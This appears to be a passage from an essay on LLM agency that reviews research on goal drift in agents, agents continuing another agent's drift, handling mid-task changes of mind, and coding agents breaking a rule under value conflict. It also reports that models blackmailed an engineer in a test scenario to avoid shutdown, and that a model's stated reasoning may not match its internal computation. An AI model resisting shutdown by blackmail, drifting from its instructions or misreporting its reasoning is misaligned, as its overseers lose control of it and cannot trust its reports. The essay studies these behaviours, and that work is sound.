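In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower without doing so. In a person this would look like akrasia. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. If so, the model was trading off the quality of the tower against a trained tendency that the instructions didn't mention. Priya's agent might likewise test its repair on one French name and stop, although it could easily have tried Polish and Vietnamese names too.

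Priya couldn't predict from a high score how the agent will respond to her message. The score measures how fully an agent pursues its goal, and an agent could fully pursue the repair and still continue after it had become pointless.

### Drifting away from a goal

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model was instructed either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The models then received emails and news stories that encouraged the other goal but never ordered them to switch. The drift score was the share of the budget that an agent put into stocks suited to its assigned goal when there was no such pressure, minus the share under pressure. Shares of 80% and 60% would give a score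 of 0.2.

When the instructions stated that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. They fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore emissions completely.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then minimise emissions and sell its polluting stocks. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and they drifted more after a longer first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted after only 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong purchases in 240 runs, some with a first phase of 64 quarters, although it sometimes failed to sell a few old stocks.

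This closely resembles habit, since the longer an agent had pursued profit, the less readily it stopped. But the agent's weights hadn't changed, so the first phase could affect it only through the text. To test whether the length of the text caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the record of the first phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, and drift mostly fell. Then they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its own replies with strings of nonsense. The more nonsense replies the text contained, the worse the agent did afterwards. They concluded that agents tend to continue patterns in the text, but regard the evidence as only suggestive because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant.

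Newer models resist pressure better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the first experiment with strongly worded instructions, and only GPT-4o-mini drifted noticeably in 30 quarters. The researchers then had each newer model take over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in the instructions. The researchers also tried a simulated emergency room and found that the effect of taking over from a drifting agent depended heavily on the setting.

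The agents that kept pursuing the wrong goal had not practiced pursuing it themselves, and a record of someone else's decisions was enough to make them continue. A rat forms a habit only through its own training, so the comparison with habit is limited.

Some of the apparent drift probably came from a misunderstanding about the budget. Several models put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones, even though their messages stated the goal correctly. When Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that the whole budget included stocks the fund already held, GPT-5-mini stopped making this mistake. De Houwer similarly warned that when people in experiments fail to change course, the cause may not be habit.

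### When the goal changes halfway

Menon and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to outcome devaluation. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote its original instructions to call for low emissions. They then ran it for another 10 quarters while messages pressed it to return to profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons in writing before it acts usually switched.

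Nobody told the agents that anything had changed. An agent that reread the text found instructions to reduce emissions, followed by 15 quarters in which it had apparently ignored them. A new employee given such a file might wonder whether the instructions were out of date. So the new goal may still have influenced agents that continued as before. But agents did better when they reasoned in writing, which suggests that some of the failures came from not thinking the situation through.

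Priya announces her change of mind. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, studied this with agents that use websites to do things like shop or look things up on a map. About 60% of the way through a task, the user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition. Claude Opus 4.5 met the user's final wishes in 91 of 165 tasks when it was told about an added requirement, compared with 22 when it wasn't. The weakest of the six models, Mistral Large 3, managed 36 with the addition and 14 without. When the user corrected a mistake, Opus succeeded more than half the time, while hardly any agent succeeded without the correction.

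The agents evidently used the new information, usually within about 10 actions. It is harder to say how much trouble the interruption caused, because the comparison runs never received the full request. Many of the tasks may have been too difficult for the weaker models even with the full request from the start.

Dialogue tests also show large differences between models. In *AgentChangeBench* (Rana and Man, 2025), customers changed what they wanted mid-conversation, and GPT-4o recovered in 92.2% of the airline bookings and a Gemini model in 48.6%.

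In Zou and colleagues' tasks, the work an agent had already done remained useful after the interruption. Priya's message, however, makes an hour's work useless and conflicts with a plan and 60 commands aimed at repairing the page. These experiments suggest that a good recent agent would start deleting the page at once, because her message is explicit and is the latest thing in the text. The greater risk is probably that the agent returns to the old plan a few commands later, when the next step in that plan is to test the repair.

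### Trained character

Instructions can also conflict with tendencies that training left in the weights. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three coding agents a series of 12 programming tasks and a rule to follow throughout. In one experiment, the rule was to save time by relying on an earlier login check instead of repeating it before each sensitive operation. The code's comments contained arguments for better security. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in every run. The tasks came in a random order, so harder tasks at the end can't explain the change.

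The agents drifted much less when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed or convenience. This asymmetry is the best evidence that the models' training mattered, because agents that simply took the comments for newer instructions should have drifted about equally in both directions. Taking them that way would have been reasonable, since some of the comments looked like official company notices. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception to the asymmetry, since it moved away from protecting privacy under pressure.

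Priya can't assume, then, that her rule about the payments code will determine what the agent does. If the agent finds comments there warning that customers' card numbers are exposed, it may be drawn into fixing the problem. Some people would want it to, but Priya most needs it to tell her about the problem.

Developers also try to shape such tendencies on purpose. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on that test. The paper compares ways of training this behaviour out of older models. Training on situations like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people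 about their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour to about zero, even though in the test the model itself faced the dilemma.

Including reasons in the training responses seems to have helped. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good responses with ethical deliberation cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 3%, while training on the same responses without the deliberation cut it only to 15%. Training on about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of advice also helped as much as training on 85 million tokens that imitated the test. These results fit Aristotle's view that a virtuous habit is more than repetition.

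Training doesn't always carry over so well to new situations, as the audits after training on test-like situations showed. The students who transferred to a new university had a similar problem when their exercise habits depended on a familiar track. It would be risky to assume that an agent that behaves well in a test has a settled character, in the sense that it would also behave well on a website its trainers never imagined.

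### Is it an agent?

Engineers call such a system an "agent", but philosophers disagree about whether the word fits. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks the question shouldn't get a yes or no answer, because agency varies along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. A language model that only produces text scores low on efficacy, since someone else has to act on what it writes. Priya's agent scores higher because it changes files itself. It is also somewhat autonomous, because it works for an hour after a single request, though it does nothing until she makes one.

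A system is minimally goal-directed if attributing a goal to it helps to predict its behaviour. A high degree of goal-directedness requires goal-directed control in the psychologists' sense, not just habit. The models that switched from pursuing profit to pursuing low emissions give some evidence of such control, because they had to combine a new goal with what they already knew about the stocks. The evidence isn't conclusive, since their training may have taught them a direct response to each kind of instruction.

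Intentionality, the ability to act for reasons, is the hardest of the five to judge. Dung thinks a system would have it if it had beliefs and could reflect on its reasons and accept or reject them. Priya's agent can write a reason for any of its commands, but that reason may not be what produced the command. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had added the ones and carried the one. But the activity they had traced showed one part of the network estimating the total while another worked out the last digit. Mazar and Wood found that people also give confident but mistaken accounts of why they acted, so a mistaken account can't by itself rule out acting for reasons.

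In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) also prefer a profile to a single threshold. Its seven capacities include planning, self-monitoring and learning from the difference between what a system expected and what happened. Priya's agent learns this way when a test fails unexpectedly, but it keeps the lesson only as long as the text lasts. Chai and Railton note that people still set most of the final goals of such systems, while the systems form only the subgoals. They don't think agency has to be limited to forming subgoals, because people and animals also revise their final goals.

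A profile of an agent's capacities doesn't show whether they work together. Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that an agent also needs ways to keep its goals from undermining one another. Someone at a party who wants both to eat and to impress people must weigh the two fairly consistently, or he will keep undoing at one moment what he achieved at another. GPT-5 mini did badly by this standard in the experiment on login checks. It left a program that skipped the check in the earlier parts and repeated it in the later ones, so the program was neither as fast nor as safe as it could have been.

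Priya's agent can use its written plan to keep its goals coherent, but the plan would work just as well for a goal she has abandoned. Qwen3-235B's pursuit of profit was perfectly consistent over all 25 quarters. This is not an objection to Shea, who adds coherence to the other requirements for agency. But it does mean that consistent behaviour over a long task is weak evidence that an agent is following its present instructions.

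The philosopher Frank Martela goes further than any of them. He argued in 2025 that some agents built on language models have functional free will, because we can best explain their behaviour by supposing that they have goals, choose between real alternatives and control their actions through their intentions. This description fits Priya's agent fairly well while it is deciding where to look for the fault, but less well if it keeps testing the repair after acknowledging her message, because its stated intention would then not be controlling its actions. Kane would deny it free will in either case, because someone else set its purposes.

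Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about language models such as ChatGPT. They hold that an autonomous agent must be a product of its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the origin and continuing source of its interactions with its surroundings. They find that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. In their view, a language model is more like a library that talks, able to take part in purposeful tasks without having any purpose itself.

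The first condition is harder to judge for Priya's agent than for a model that answers one question. Nothing the agent does in the hour affects its weights, but its commands change the text, which changes what it does next. So if the agent is the whole running system, its activity does affect the agent. Butlin's account of Leela raised the same difficulty about what counts as part of the learner. Barandiaran and Almendros have a stronger case on goals. The agent may bring a concern for security that Priya never mentioned, but that concern came from its training, and nothing suggests that the agent created it.

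### Whose effort is in the weights?

The agent's skill comes largely from predicting manuals, forum posts and comments written by people who fixed faults like this one, so the effort stored in its weights was mostly theirs. This matters if an agent has to have learned for itself, as Räz (2016) argues in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*. Agency requires control, which requires that the mechanism behind an action belong to the agent. Räz thinks agents come to own that mechanism by acting on the world and learning what succeeds.

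Räz's example is a program that defends a line against an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow before each move, and the defender has to block that move. At first the arrows mean nothing to the defender, so it moves at random. Each success makes the response that led to it more likely, and eventually the defender follows the arrows. In his view, the designers gradually hand over control, because how the program responds to an arrow depends less and less on them.

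Much of a language model's training consists of learning to predict text. Its predictions are corrected against the text, but unlike the defender, it doesn't act on anything and find out what works. Developers often then use reinforcement learning, which is much more like the defender's training. On Räz's argument, then, Priya's agent would have a better claim to the skills it acquired by attempting programming tasks than to those it picked up from forums. Butlin would make a similar distinction.

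The fact that the effort was other people's is not a sufficient objection by itself, because humans also benefit from effort they didn't make. A junior developer who learned about accents from a manual relies on work she didn't do, and Clara, the bookkeeper with scrupulous parents, owes much of her honesty to their effort. But both have tried out what they received and could have found it inadequate. A model has less opportunity to do this while it learns to predict texts, though it gets some once it starts work. If the standard fix from the forums fails on Priya's website, the agent can see that and look for another.

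van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, ask for something more individual. What an agent does must depend on what that particular system has learned and achieved over time, which they call its accessible history. They judged that the language models of the time were not yet agents, but they thought that adding suitable memory and tools might change this. By their standard the weights are a poor place to look for an agent's own effort. Many other agents may be running on the same weights at the same moment, and none of them has ever seen Priya's website. Only the text of the past hour, with its plan and its failed tests, belongs to this agent in particular.

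But that text may not be the agent's own work either. Suppose another agent did the first half hour and the software then switched models without notice. Judging by the funds that GPT-4o-mini led astray, the new agent might carry on with the old plan as if it had written it. It would be a little like Beth, who woke up in hospital with a desire that someone else had implanted in her. But the new agent could also run the tests again, discover that the first agent had misidentified the cause and write a different plan. Its next commands would then depend on something it had found out itself.
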